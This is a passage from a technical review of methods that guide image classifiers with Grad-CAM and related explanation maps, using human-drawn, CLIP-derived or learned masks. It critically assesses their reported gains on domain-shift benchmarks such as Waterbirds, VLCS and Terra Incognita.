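The remaining distance uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images x and y by brightness, contrast and structure:

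L_SSIM = 1 − l^p × c^q × s^r

- brightness: l = (2μ_xμ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)
- contrast: c = (2σ_xσ_y + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)
- structure: s = (σ_xy + C₃) / (σ_xσ_y + C₃)

Here μ is an image's mean pixel value, σ its standard deviation, and σ_xy the covariance of the two images. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero, and the exponents set how much each part counts. If a map has exactly the prototype's shape but half its brightness everywhere, then, ignoring the constants, s is 1 and both l and c are 0.8, so the loss is 0.36 with all exponents at 1. Setting p and q to zero would score only the shape, which could be sensible for Grad-CAM because min-max scaling has already made the map's overall brightness arbitrary.

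### What the prototypes gained

The experiments cover three networks and two datasets. The researchers trained each combination with the classification loss alone and with each of six map losses, since both versions of the loss can use any of the three distances. They report these test accuracies:

| Network and dataset | No map loss (%) | Best of six map losses (%) | Worst of six map losses (%) |
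|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 98.92 | 99.00 | 98.72 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 99.61 | 99.65 | 99.49 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, MNIST | 99.71 | 99.72 | 99.47 |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 91.14 | 91.32 | 90.85 |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 94.82 | 94.99 | 94.72 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, Fashion-MNIST | 94.79 | 94.77 | 94.36 |

ResNet-18's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 94.82% to 94.99%, a gain of 17 images out of the 10,000 in the test set. The higher figure is the best of six attempts, and the best of six would tend to beat a single baseline run even if the map loss had no effect. Across all 36 comparisons with the baseline, accuracy was higher with the map loss in 9, equal in 1 and lower in 26. On average, the map loss lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points.

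None of the six losses beats the baseline when averaged over the six rows. The batch loss with L2 gave ResNet-18 its best result on both datasets but gave ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny its worst result on Fashion-MNIST. Each figure appears to come from a single training run. In the earlier MNIST experiment, the reconstruction network's accuracy ranged from 98.0% to 98.6% across six seeds, so differences as small as those in the table could easily be noise.

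The researchers also retrained the two larger networks on images enlarged to 112 × 112 pixels, using the batch loss with L1. On Fashion-MNIST, ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny reached 95.01% and ResNet-18 reached 94.99%. They report no baseline at this size, so the improvement could come entirely from the larger images.

The October 2025 version of *Batch-CAM* claims a "consistent improvement in classification accuracy" for the batch losses, but they beat the baseline in 7 of 18 comparisons. Its abstract also claims shorter training times, but only relative to the researchers' own older code. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only simple images and recommend trying more complex datasets where shortcuts are more common, such as medical images.

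As with the earlier papers, the evidence for better maps is mostly pictures. Some of these could help with debugging. For pullovers that the network misclassified, the averaged map moves from the torso and sleeves to the bottom of the garment. For misclassified ankle boots, it highlights the lower part of the shoe, which looks similar in sneakers, rather than the ankle.

### Why these targets suit digits better than photographs

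Brightness is a usable target on MNIST because the object is bright and the background is black, but in photographs the object can be darker than the background. For example, in a 2 × 2 image of a crow on snow, the crow might fill the top-left cell with a brightness of 0.1 and the snow the other three with 0.9. A map that highlights only the crow then has a mean squared error of 0.81, while one that highlights only the snow has an error of 0.01. The loss would therefore reward the network for relying on the background. A white gull on dark water would get a suitable target only because it happens to be brighter than the water.

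Fashion-MNIST has a milder form of the problem, even though its backgrounds are black. Ignesti and colleagues concluded that an item's silhouette isn't enough to reconstruct what the classifier needs. Shirts, coats and pullovers have similar outlines, so a network has to tell them apart by details such as collars and buttons, which may be no brighter than the rest of the garment.

A class average also requires the objects to line up. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, and most Fashion-MNIST shoes point the same way. Suppose instead that an object appears equally often in each of four cells, with a brightness of 1 on a black background. The class average is then 0.25 everywhere. A map that highlights any single cell has a mean squared error of 0.1875, whether or not the object is in that cell, so the per-image loss doesn't favour the correct map.

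Averaging the maps as well removes part of this difficulty. If a batch contains one image for each of the four positions, four correct maps average to 0.25 everywhere and match the prototype exactly, at least before any rescaling. However, four maps that each highlight a wrong cell also match it if the four cells are all different.

The average can even favour a shortcut. For example, if most camera-trap photographs of a species come from one fixed camera, their average will look much like an empty photograph of that location. A network trained to match it would learn to highlight the brighter parts of the scenery, which changes at a new location. Ignesti and colleagues suggest using generative models to produce richer prototypes, but a model trained on the same photographs could reproduce the same scenery.

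### The missing test on new domains

No published study seems to have trained a classifier to reconstruct an image or prototype from its map and then measured the classifier's accuracy on an unseen domain. The closest study is *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), which aligns class activation maps with one another instead of comparing them with images. One of its experiments uses CDANN for this, a method that trains a network's features so that a second network can't predict which domain an image of a given class came from.

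Neither CDANN nor any of the other additions tested with it helped when the settings were chosen using only the training domains. Some did better when the settings were chosen using the test domain, a practice that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had ruled out. CDANN's results also varied widely between runs on some domains, such as art, so a single lucky run could have made it look effective. Batch-CAM's results come from single runs, so they could also be due to luck.

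Coloured MNIST would be an easy next test for reconstruction because it also shows digits on a black background. But there is little reason to expect higher accuracy, since a network could reproduce the digit in its map and still classify by colour.

### Detecting unfamiliar images is a different task

Some research combines heatmaps and reconstruction for a different goal, out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging images that differ from the training data, for example so that a person can check them. A detector can do this perfectly without improving the classifier's answers, because it doesn't have to identify the object.

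In *Leveraging Visual Attention for out-of-distribution Detection*, Cultrera, Seidenari and Del Bimbo trained a vision transformer on camera-trap photographs, using a set of more than 60,000 images of 15 animal species and leaving out some of the species. They then trained an autoencoder on the transformer's attention maps, which aren't Grad-CAM maps. The autoencoder is a network that compresses each 128 × 128 pixel map into 512 numbers and rebuilds the map from them. Because it was trained only on maps of familiar species, it should rebuild maps of other species less accurately, so a large error marks the image as unfamiliar.

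The standard metric for such detectors, AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The autoencoder scored 92.6% on the omitted species, compared with 57.4% for a detector that used only the classifier's highest class probability. On photographs from the camera traps behind Terra Incognita, which shared no species with the training data, it scored 99.3%. Those photographs also came from different places and cameras, which may have made them easier to detect. The classifier's accuracy on familiar species was 94.3% with either detector, because training the autoencoder doesn't change the classifier.

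Hornauer and Belagiannis, in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also leave the classifier fixed. They train a decoder, a network that turns the classifier's features and predicted class into a heatmap. The target heatmap is blank for a familiar image, and for an unfamiliar one it is the pixel-by-pixel difference between that image and the training image of the predicted class with the closest features. They use the heatmap's average strength as the score for detecting unfamiliar images. Training the decoder requires unfamiliar images, and they used 10,000 for a ResNet-18 classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The method's average AUROC with this classifier was 96.5%, compared with 92.3% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

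Ordinary Grad-CAM maps can also be used to detect unfamiliar images, but the results are erratic. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (2025) compares several kinds of map on skin-image classifiers. When the unfamiliar images came from RSNA, another medical collection, detection with Grad-CAM scored 91.2% for a ResNet-18 but 65.9% for a ResNet-50. The paper's own method, which combines maps from several depths of the network, scored 99.6% for the ResNet-18.

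Detecting unfamiliar images and classifying images from new domains can call for opposite responses to the same picture. Hornauer and Belagiannis brightened a photograph of a horse until much of the animal was hard to recognise. They wanted their detector to flag the result as unfamiliar, whereas a classifier built for new domains should still label it a horse. The detector's heatmap did grow stronger as the brightness increased.

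## Matching the map to regions marked by people

A person can show a network which part of a photograph matters, for example by drawing a box around a bird or marking the areas to ignore. Training on these regions has raised accuracy on Waterbirds and, by a small amount, on six unseen domains. It can also lower accuracy on images like those in the training set, where the background often helps identify the object.

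### From input gradients to Grad-CAM

The idea began with a different kind of map. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised a network's input gradients, which measure how much its output would change if a pixel changed slightly. For each image n, someone supplies a grid A, where A_nd is 1 if pixel d is irrelevant to the label and 0 otherwise. The added loss is:

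λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

Here x_nd is the pixel's value and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k. Unmarked pixels drop out of the sum, so the loss only discourages reliance on the marked ones. Ross and colleagues also considered requiring large gradients in relevant areas, but decided against it because a confident network can have small gradients even for pixels it rightly uses, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

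One test of the penalty used Decoy MNIST, where each digit image has a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network trained without the penalty scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on ordinary MNIST. Marking the squares as irrelevant, so that the penalty applied to them, returned accuracy to the level on ordinary MNIST.

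λ₁ is hard to choose using held-out images from the training domain, because they contain the same decoys and a network that relies on the decoys still scores well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equal. Their results changed little when one was ten times the other.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, moved the penalty to the last convolutional layer and linked it to Grad-CAM. However, their formula penalises the gradient in each marked cell without multiplying it by the feature maps. In a ResNet that gradient is the same in every cell, so the formula couldn't tell a bird from water. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe a version that uses the Grad-CAM map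 itself:

explanation loss = Σ (A(i, j) × map(i, j))²

### Heat outside the region and heat inside it

This penalty lets the network use any unmarked part of the image. Other losses demand heat over the whole object. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four losses of both kinds. Let M be 1 inside a box around the object and 0 outside it, and let N be the map's positive part, scaled to a maximum of 1. For such a map, the losses are:

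- RRR*: Σ (1 − M) × N², which penalises heat outside the box
- Energy: −Σ (M × N) / Σ N, which is minus the fraction of the heat that lies inside the box
- L1: the average of |M − N|, which demands full heat everywhere inside the box and none outside
- per-pixel cross-entropy: −Σ (M × log N) / Σ M, which demands heat inside the box and ignores everything outside

Suppose a gull fills the top row of a 2 × 2 map and water fills the bottom row. One network relies almost entirely on the gull's head, and its map is [[1, 0.1], [0, 0]]. Another uses the whole gull and some of the water, and its map is [[1, 1], [0.5, 0]].

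| Loss | Head only | Whole gull and some water |
|---|---|---|
| RRR* | 0 | 0.25 |
| Energy | −1 | −0.8 |
| L1 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | 1.15 | 0 |

The RRR* and Energy losses are lower for the network that does not use the water. The L1 and per-pixel cross-entropy losses are lower for the other network, because missing heat on the gull's body adds more to them than heat on the water does.

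Energy has a weakness too, because it measures a proportion. If the second network raised the total heat on the gull from 2 to 4.5, the fraction inside the box would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the water would still add as much to the score as before.

Friedrich and colleagues compared the Grad-CAM penalty with HINT, a method that rewards heat in relevant regions, on a version of Fashion-MNIST with decoy squares. On clean test images, an unguided network scored 58.3%, a network trained with HINT scored 58.2%, and one trained with the Grad-CAM penalty scored 78.6%. The original penalty on input gradients gave 89.4%, about the same as a network trained without decoys (89.1%). Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain some of the gap between the two penalties, because a cell that contains part of the square can also contain part of the garment.

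Rewarding heat may not fully explain HINT's failure, though. When Friedrich and colleagues gave it deliberately incomplete masks, its accuracy rose by 21 points. It is hard to see why worse masks would help so much, so the training settings may have been the problem. On the digit version, HINT worked nearly as well as the penalty, with 96.6% against 97.4%.

A network can also still learn other shortcuts when people mark only a known one. Friedrich and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured patches. Penalising Grad-CAM heat on the patches reduced their measure of that heat from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. When they penalised input gradients on the patches instead, an example map highlighted the photograph's dark corners, which may be another shortcut. An outline of the lesion would have excluded both the patches and the corners.

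All these losses treat stray heat the same whether it lies next to the object or at the far edge of the picture. In *Distance-Aware eXplanation Based Learning*, Hagos, Belton and colleagues (2023) argue that the penalty should grow with distance, partly because Grad-CAM maps have blurry edges. Their loss measures how far the map's overlap with a marked shortcut is from the object's centre. They report 90.4% on decoy Fashion-MNIST, compared with 89.4% for the input-gradient penalty. But they took the lower figure from earlier work and searched for the best network design for their own method, so the difference may not come from the loss. As printed, the loss depends on which cells overlap and not on how bright they are, so it would give the network no gradient for dimming them.

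### Boxes on photographs and on Waterbirds

Rao and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs that often show several labelled objects. They used boxes because these take much less work to draw than outlines. For a given classification score, Energy put the largest share of heat inside the boxes. L1's maps best matched the shape of the boxes, which isn't obviously desirable, since a box around an object also contains some background. Within the boxes, Energy put more of the heat on the object itself.

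Guidance at the last layer improved the maps of every type of network tested. Guidance at the input worked well for B-cos networks, which have built-in explanations, but the input-level maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 stayed noisy. The last-layer maps used for the ResNet-50 are Grad-CAM maps without the ReLU.

Their test of a changed mix of groups used the harsher version of Waterbirds, where two of the four groups are missing from training. They supplied boxes for only 1% of the training images. They also removed the two missing groups from the validation set, so the test distribution couldn't influence their choice of checkpoint. The ResNet-50 with last-layer guidance got these accuracies:

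| Test images | No guidance (%) | Energy (%) | L1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 39.6 | 56.1 | 57.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 53.7 | 60.7 | 55.4 |
| All | 70.8 | 78.1 | 77.8 |

With Energy, accuracy on the worst group rose by 16.5 points. This gain is much larger than the differences between published baselines on PACS, though the guided figures are averages of only four runs, and some varied by 7 points. The guided network still does poorly on these images, since guessing would be right half the time.

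The paper's main results are for a B-cos network guided at the input. Energy raised its accuracy on waterbirds on land, which the paper calls the "worst group", from 43.4% to 56.1%. But the network was less accurate on landbirds on water, where accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose by about 3 points. The choice of layer mattered for the ResNet-50 as well. With Energy at the input, its accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 53.7% to 47.9%.

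### Six unseen domains from one source

In 2021, another group of researchers tested human-drawn outlines on unseen domains. They didn't add an explanation loss. Instead, they used the Grad-CAM map to decide which parts of the feature maps a ResNet-50 could use. Every fifth epoch, they did the following for each training image:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the true class after the network's last block.
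2. Check whether the map's brightest cell lies on the object, using an outline drawn by a person.
3. If it does, keep the feature-map cells where the Grad-CAM map is positive. If it doesn't, keep the cells inside the outline. Set all other cells to zero.
4. Classify the image from what remains, and update the weights using the ordinary classification loss.

The other four epochs were ordinary training. When the brightest cell is in the wrong place, the network has to classify the image from the object's cells alone, so it must learn features that work in those cells. The check is lenient, however, because if the brightest cell is on the gull, any water with positive heat stays too. Removing the background also doesn't directly train the network to respond less to it, and the background is available again in the next epoch.

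The researchers trained the network on about 25,000 MS COCO photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, horse and truck, and tested it on six kinds of image it had not seen: computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. Accuracy rose with guidance in all six, by an average of 2.56% in relative terms. Accuracy with guidance ranged from 14.5% on doodles to 85.0% on paintings and averaged 51.3%, so the average gain was probably about 1.3 percentage points. Accuracy on new MS COCO photographs hardly changed, at 62.0% with guidance and 61.9% without.

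Training on PASCAL VOC instead, with about 11,000 images in 14 classes, gave similar results. Guidance also added to the benefit of random changes to colour, contrast and sharpness, which suggests that it has an effect that those changes don't.

Part of the gain may come from how the researchers chose their settings. They tried the method after each of the network's four blocks and at intervals of 5, 10 and 15 epochs, and compared the results on the test domains. Average accuracy ranged from 50.4% to 51.3%, and their main results use the best combination. If they chose it because of its test accuracy, they went against Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's recommendation not to use the test domains to choose settings. The weakest setting would still be about 0.4 points better than no guidance.

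### Adding the map of the wrong class

Human marks can be graded heatmaps instead of boxes. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) trained detectors of computer-generated faces to match their class activation maps to the regions people considered important. The explanation loss was the mean squared error between the class activation map and the human heatmap.

A map for the correct class can be misleading in a two-class task, because the decision depends only on the difference between the two class scores. For example, suppose each map has one cell for the bird and one for the water, and the waterbird map is (4, 1) while the landbird map is (4, 0). The waterbird map is brightest on the bird, as a person would want, but the bird adds the same amount to both scores, so only the water affects the decision.

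Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, therefore use both maps. Let h be the human map, t the map for the correct class and f the map for the wrong class. After scaling maps to run from 0 to 1, they compare three explanation losses with the CYBORG baseline:

- Baseline: MSE(h, t)
- Difference: MSE(h, t − f), with the subtraction done before scaling
- Per-class: MSE(h, t) + MSE(1 − h, f)
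- Contrast: MSE(h, t) + MSE(1 − t, f)

In the example, a person would mark the bird, so h is (1, 0). The baseline loss is zero, because the waterbird map scales to (1, 0). The Difference loss is 1, the highest possible value, because t − f is (0, 1).

They trained DenseNet-121 networks, ten for each loss, on three tasks. The first was to find abnormal chest X-rays, with test images similar to the training images. The second was to detect attempts to fool an iris scanner, for example with printed eyes or patterned contact lenses. The training images for this task did not include the type of attack used in the test. The third was to detect faces made by six image generators, most of which were absent from training. The scores are AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

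| Loss | Chest X-rays | Iris attacks | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.602 |
| Difference | 0.857 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
| Per-class | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Contrast | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.609 |

The only large gain is on generated faces, and it doesn't extend to every generator. The training faces included images from StyleGAN2. Difference raised the score on StyleGAN2 from 0.713 to 0.804 and also helped on three related generators, but it lowered the score on ProGAN from 0.576 to 0.555 and on StarGAN from 0.376 to 0.348. Difference therefore seems to help more on domains close to the training data than on distant ones.

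Contrast beat the baseline on all seven types of iris attack, but by only 0.001 to 0.006, far less than the variation between runs. The Per-class and Contrast losses also give the maps twice as much weight relative to classification as the baseline does, which could affect their results. The baseline already trains on human maps, so these figures don't measure any gain over ERM.

### How much annotation is needed

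Marking regions in a whole training set would be expensive, but marking a small fraction of the images may be enough. Ross and colleagues built a toy dataset in which two rules both predicted the label, and penalised the network for using the rule it normally learned. Switching the network to the other rule took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. When they included annotated images in every batch, 50 were enough.

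Rao and colleagues found something similar with photographs from PASCAL VOC. Training with boxes for 25 images, 1% of the training set, raised the share of a B-cos network's heat inside the boxes by up to 23 points. The F1 score, a measure of classification performance, fell by only 0.3 points. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them. These results mostly concern where the heat falls, but the Waterbirds gains show that annotating 1% of the images can also be enough to improve accuracy.

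The boxes don't need to be precise either, at least with the Energy loss. Enlarging them by up to 50% barely affected its results but clearly harmed those of the L1 loss, which trains the model to highlight all the extra background.

Incomplete masks can be more harmful than oversized boxes, which still exclude most of the background. If a mask covers only half of a decoy, the classifier can still use the other half. Friedrich and colleagues say that incomplete masks worked nearly as well as correct ones, but this isn't true of the Grad-CAM penalty. With incomplete masks, its gain fell from 18.5 to 9.5 points on decoy digits and from 20.3 to 12.4 points on decoy clothes.

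The money spent on marking regions could instead buy more labelled images. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more an unguided network needed to match a guided one. It needed 2.4 times as many for iris attacks and 6.1 times as many for chest X-rays. For generated faces, it did not match the guided network even with extra data. Whether annotation is cheaper depends on what a marked region costs compared with a new labelled image. The X-ray regions came from tracking doctors' eyes as they read the scans, which requires no drawing. Masks made by other models could remove the need for eye tracking too.

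### When the background is useful evidence

People often recognise objects partly from their surroundings, and a network that ignores those surroundings loses useful information. For example, a blurry shape is more likely to be a bicycle if a person is sitting above it. On ordinary photographs, Rao and colleagues generally found a trade-off in which classification got worse as more of the map's heat moved into the boxes. There was little reason to expect a gain, because the test photographs had the same useful backgrounds as the training ones. Some guided networks still improved on both measures, by up to 1.4 points of F1.

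Schramowski and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off on images of sugar beet leaves. Their network had to detect a leaf disease but was partly using the gel under the leaves. Guiding it away from the gel with a penalty lowered accuracy from 99% to 95% on images with the original background, where the shortcut still worked. The guided network did better than the unguided one when the background was replaced, so that the shortcut no longer worked. It scored 87% against 81% when the replacement was the background's average colour, and 82% against 50% when it was the average colour of the whole image.

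The 2021 experiment on six domains guided the network only every fifth epoch. The researchers argued that constant guidance would make the network ignore context completely and hurt accuracy in both old and new domains. They didn't report testing this, but their method improved accuracy on new domains without lowering it on familiar photographs.

The marked region can also be the background. Rao and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task so that the network had to identify land or water, and marked everything outside the bird's bounding box as relevant. Energy guidance at the last layer raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 46.3% to 56.5% on images of waterbirds on land, but accuracy on landbirds on water fell from 60.4% to 59.4%. A B-cos network guided at the input improved on both groups, by 6 to 7 points. In either task, someone has to know which region is relevant before training starts.

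## Matching the map to masks made by other models

Other models can mark the relevant region of a photograph, so people don't have to draw it. These masks have raised accuracy on Waterbirds and on photographs with unusual backgrounds, in one case by as much as human masks did. The results are less consistent when the new domain changes the object's appearance as well as its background. The method with the largest reported gains uses masks of object parts, but almost none of its improvement comes from the loss on its Grad-CAM maps.

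### Using CLIP to find the bird

In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) get their masks from CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a sentence. They compute a Grad-CAM map of this score for "an image of a bird" and another for "a photo of a bird", average the two, and scale the result to run from 0 to 1. The person training the classifier only has to know that the task is about birds.

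Let A be CLIP's map, x the image and y the classifier's output. The explanation loss is:

λ × average of |∂y/∂x × (1 − A)|

This method is close to the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it uses a graded mask. The target comes from Grad-CAM, while the loss acts on a different kind of map.

On Waterbirds, this guidance raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 76.5%. On the harsher version, where every training bird is on its usual background, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 56.7%. These are averages of ten runs. CLIP scored only 43.5% on its worst group when Petryk and colleagues used it as the classifier. A model can therefore supply useful masks for a task it does badly, as long as it can find the object.

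The researchers chose their settings using validation images in which half the birds of each class are on the wrong background, as in the test set. They did the same for the unguided network, so the comparison is fair, but someone without such images might choose worse settings.

They also changed the task but kept the same training images. In the harsher version, the labels fit the background as well as they fit the bird. With prompts such as "a photo of a landscape", worst-group accuracy at recognising the background rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. When bird and background disagree, the right answer for one task is wrong for the other. A general benefit from adding a penalty could therefore hardly explain both gains, so the content of the masks must matter.

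Petryk and colleagues also tried penalising the classifier's own Grad-CAM map where CLIP's map was low. On validation images from the milder version, this gave 84.4% average class accuracy, compared with 87.3% for the penalty on input gradients. With masks from a transformer version of CLIP, the Grad-CAM penalty gave 87.2% and the input-gradient penalty gave 88.3%.

The method cannot check whether CLIP's map is correct. In the researchers' examples of failure, CLIP missed the bird and the trained classifier kept using the background. A blank map would be worse, because 1 − A would equal 1 everywhere and the loss would penalise reliance on everything in the image, including the bird. If one prompt gives a blank map, the researchers use the map from the other prompt.

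### Fine-tuning transformers on 1,500 images

Masks can also correct a network that has already finished its training. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned seven vision transformers on three images from each of 500 ImageNet classes. Instead of Grad-CAM, they used a relevance map R that combines attention values with gradients. With S as the object mask, their loss has three parts:

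- background: the mean of (R × (1 − S))², which penalises relevance outside the object
- foreground: the mean of (R × S − 1)², which rewards relevance on the object
- confidence: the cross-entropy between the network's output and the class it already ranks highest

The background part has nearly seven times the weight of the foreground part, because training the network to treat the whole object as relevant could stop it from concentrating on distinctive features. The confidence part keeps the network's predictions stable. Without it, accuracy collapsed even though the maps came to resemble the masks.

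Chefer and colleagues compared human masks with masks from TokenCut, which finds the main object using a transformer trained without labels. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the seven networks, in percentage points:

| Test images | Human masks | TokenCut masks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet: objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | +5.0 | +5.0 |
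| ImageNet-R: art, sculptures and other renditions | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch: sketches | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| ImageNet: familiar photographs | −0.8 | −0.5 |

The gains are largest on real photographs and smallest on sketches. Chefer and colleagues point out that art and sketches often have a plain background or none, which leaves little for the masks to correct. They chose the learning rate using ImageNet images only, so the gains don't come from tuning on the test domains.

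The loss can't detect a wrong mask. If TokenCut marked the grass instead of the lemon lying on it, the background part would suppress the lemon and the foreground part would reward the grass. The results suggest that such errors were too rare to matter over 1,500 images. They might be more common in cluttered scenes.

### A masker that learns with the classifier

Hong and colleagues argue that masks from general-purpose segmenters make poor targets because they aren't tailored to the task. In one of their examples, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) marks the surroundings of some dogs instead of the dogs. Their method, ALIGN, therefore trains its own masker, a small convolutional network that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1.

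Let M be the mask and f_y the classifier's probability for the correct class. The masker tries to make the classifier confident when it sees only the masked region, and unconfident when it sees only the rest:

d = f_y(x × M) − f_y(x × (1 − M))

masker loss = (d − 1)² + λ₁ × size of M + λ₂ × roughness of M

The size term is the sum of the mask's values, and the roughness term is the average difference between neighbouring pixels. The researchers set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 1. (They probably average the size over pixels as well, because a sum over 224 × 224 pixels would swamp the first term, which can't exceed 4.)

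The classifier has a loss of its own:

classifier loss = classification loss + λ₃ × BCE(Grad-CAM map, M) + λ₄ × mixup loss

BCE is binary cross-entropy. The mixup loss is computed on a blend of two images of the same class. It trains the network to classify the blend correctly, to give it a map that is the same blend of the two original maps, and to keep that map sparse. Both λ₃ and λ₄ are 0.1 on VLCS and 0.2 on Terra Incognita.

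The classifier first trains alone for 200 iterations, using the classification and mixup losses, so that it doesn't learn from unreliable early masks. Each of the next 100 iterations updates the masker with the classifier fixed, then the classifier with the masker fixed.

This design has a serious weakness, because the masker learns to mark whatever the classifier already uses. Suppose a classifier relies on water to recognise waterbirds, and gives a probability of 0.9 when shown only the water and 0.3 when shown only the gull. A mask over the gull gives d = −0.6 and a first term of 2.56, while a mask over the water gives d = 0.6 and 0.16. The masker would therefore mark the water, and the next classifier update would reward a map that highlights it.

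The warm-up may not prevent this, since networks can learn a shortcut early, as Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network did. ALIGN's masker also has little capacity to recognise objects by itself. It has two blocks of 3 × 3 filters followed by a 1 × 1 filter. If each block contains a single convolution and doesn't shrink the image, each mask value depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels.

### ALIGN's results by domain

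Hong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on one domain at a time and tested it on each of the others. This is harder than the usual test, which trains on all domains but one. The table averages their results over the three test domains for each training domain:

| Training domain | ERM (%) | ALIGN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS, VOC2007 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 71.2 | 77.2 |
| VLCS, Caltech101 | 44.2 | 46.6 |
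| VLCS, SUN09 | 65.9 | 63.0 |
| Terra Incognita, L38 | 13.3 | 23.6 |
| Terra Incognita, L43 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| Terra Incognita, L46 | 41.1 | 39.5 |
| Terra Incognita, L100 | 30.2 | 28.8 |

On VLCS, ALIGN was the most accurate of the five methods compared in 8 of the 12 pairs of training and test domains. It averaged 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ERM. Most of the gain came from networks trained on LabelMe, and networks trained on SUN09 got worse.

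The results for new camera locations, which appear only in the appendix of Hong and colleagues' longer version, are weaker. ALIGN was the most accurate method in 1 of 12 pairs of training and test locations. It averaged 31.8%, compared with 31.1% for ERM and 34.5% for SGDrop, a method that hides the features a network relies on most. ALIGN's small lead over ERM depends on one pair, training at L38 and testing at L100, where ALIGN reached 43.0% and ERM 18.8%. Without that pair, ALIGN would be 1.5 points behind ERM on average. The tables don't show how much the results vary between runs.

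The paper compares different masks only on new images from the training domain. Averaged over the eight domains, accuracy was 82.8% with no mask loss, 82.1% with SAM's masks, 82.4% with a grey copy of the image as the mask, and 84.2% with ALIGN's learned masks. Hong and colleagues write that SAM's masks and the grey images did better than no mask loss, but SAM's masks lowered accuracy in six of the eight domains.

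The row for "no mask loss" has exactly the same numbers as the row for DRE, an earlier method that also trains on blended images and maps. If DRE is ALIGN without the masks, then the tests on new domains include the missing comparison between training with and without masks. DRE averaged 64.2% on VLCS and 32.7% on Terra Incognita, so adding the masks would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points on VLCS and lowered it by 0.9 points on Terra Incognita.

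The researchers also compared the masks directly by adding noise to everything outside each mask and giving the altered images to trained classifiers. On VOC2007, ERM scored 80.0% with SAM's masks and 85.9% with ALIGN's. But a mask that kept more of the photograph would also do well on this test. Four volunteers who compared the masks by eye preferred ALIGN's 149 times and SAM's 115 times, a fairly narrow lead for a masker designed for the task.

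### Which benchmarks fit the proof

The proof that Hong and colleagues offer for well-guided models relies on pairs of images with exactly the same object pixels and different backgrounds. It limits how much the mean squared error can change between domains:

change in error ≤ 4 × |average output in new domain − average output in old domain|

They argue that this holds for outputs and labels between −1 and 1 if the distribution of labels stays the same. But the formula is wrong as written. Suppose the correct output is always 0, and a classifier outputs 0 for every training image but −1 and 1 equally often in the new domain. Its average output is 0 in both domains, so the formula allows no change in error, yet the error rises from 0 to 1. The bound does hold if the images come in matched pairs and the right-hand side uses the average size of the difference between the outputs in each pair.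 The general argument still holds, but it depends even more on finding the same object in both domains.

Few benchmarks meet this condition:

- Waterbirds fits almost perfectly, because its makers pasted cut-out birds onto both kinds of background.
- Spawrious comes close, since the same image generator draws each breed against different backgrounds.
- VLCS fits only in part. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *TIDE*, attribute its shifts mainly to background and viewpoint, and a new viewpoint changes how the object looks.
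- Terra Incognita also fits only in part, because infrared and white-flash cameras record the same animal differently.
- PACS doesn't fit, because a sketch of a dog shares few pixels with a photograph of one.
- Coloured MNIST doesn't fit either, because the shortcut is on the digit itself.

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS and Terra Incognita, so its mixed results aren't evidence for or against the theory. Waterbirds would be a better test and would show whether the masker marks the water.

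Another lemma shows that, in the training domain, the best possible classifier using the whole object is at least as accurate as the best one using only part of it. The reasoning is correct, but it also implies that the best classifier using both the object and the background is at least as accurate as the best one using the object alone. The lemma therefore gives no reason to expect masks to improve accuracy on images from that domain.

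### Combining a grey target with adversarial training

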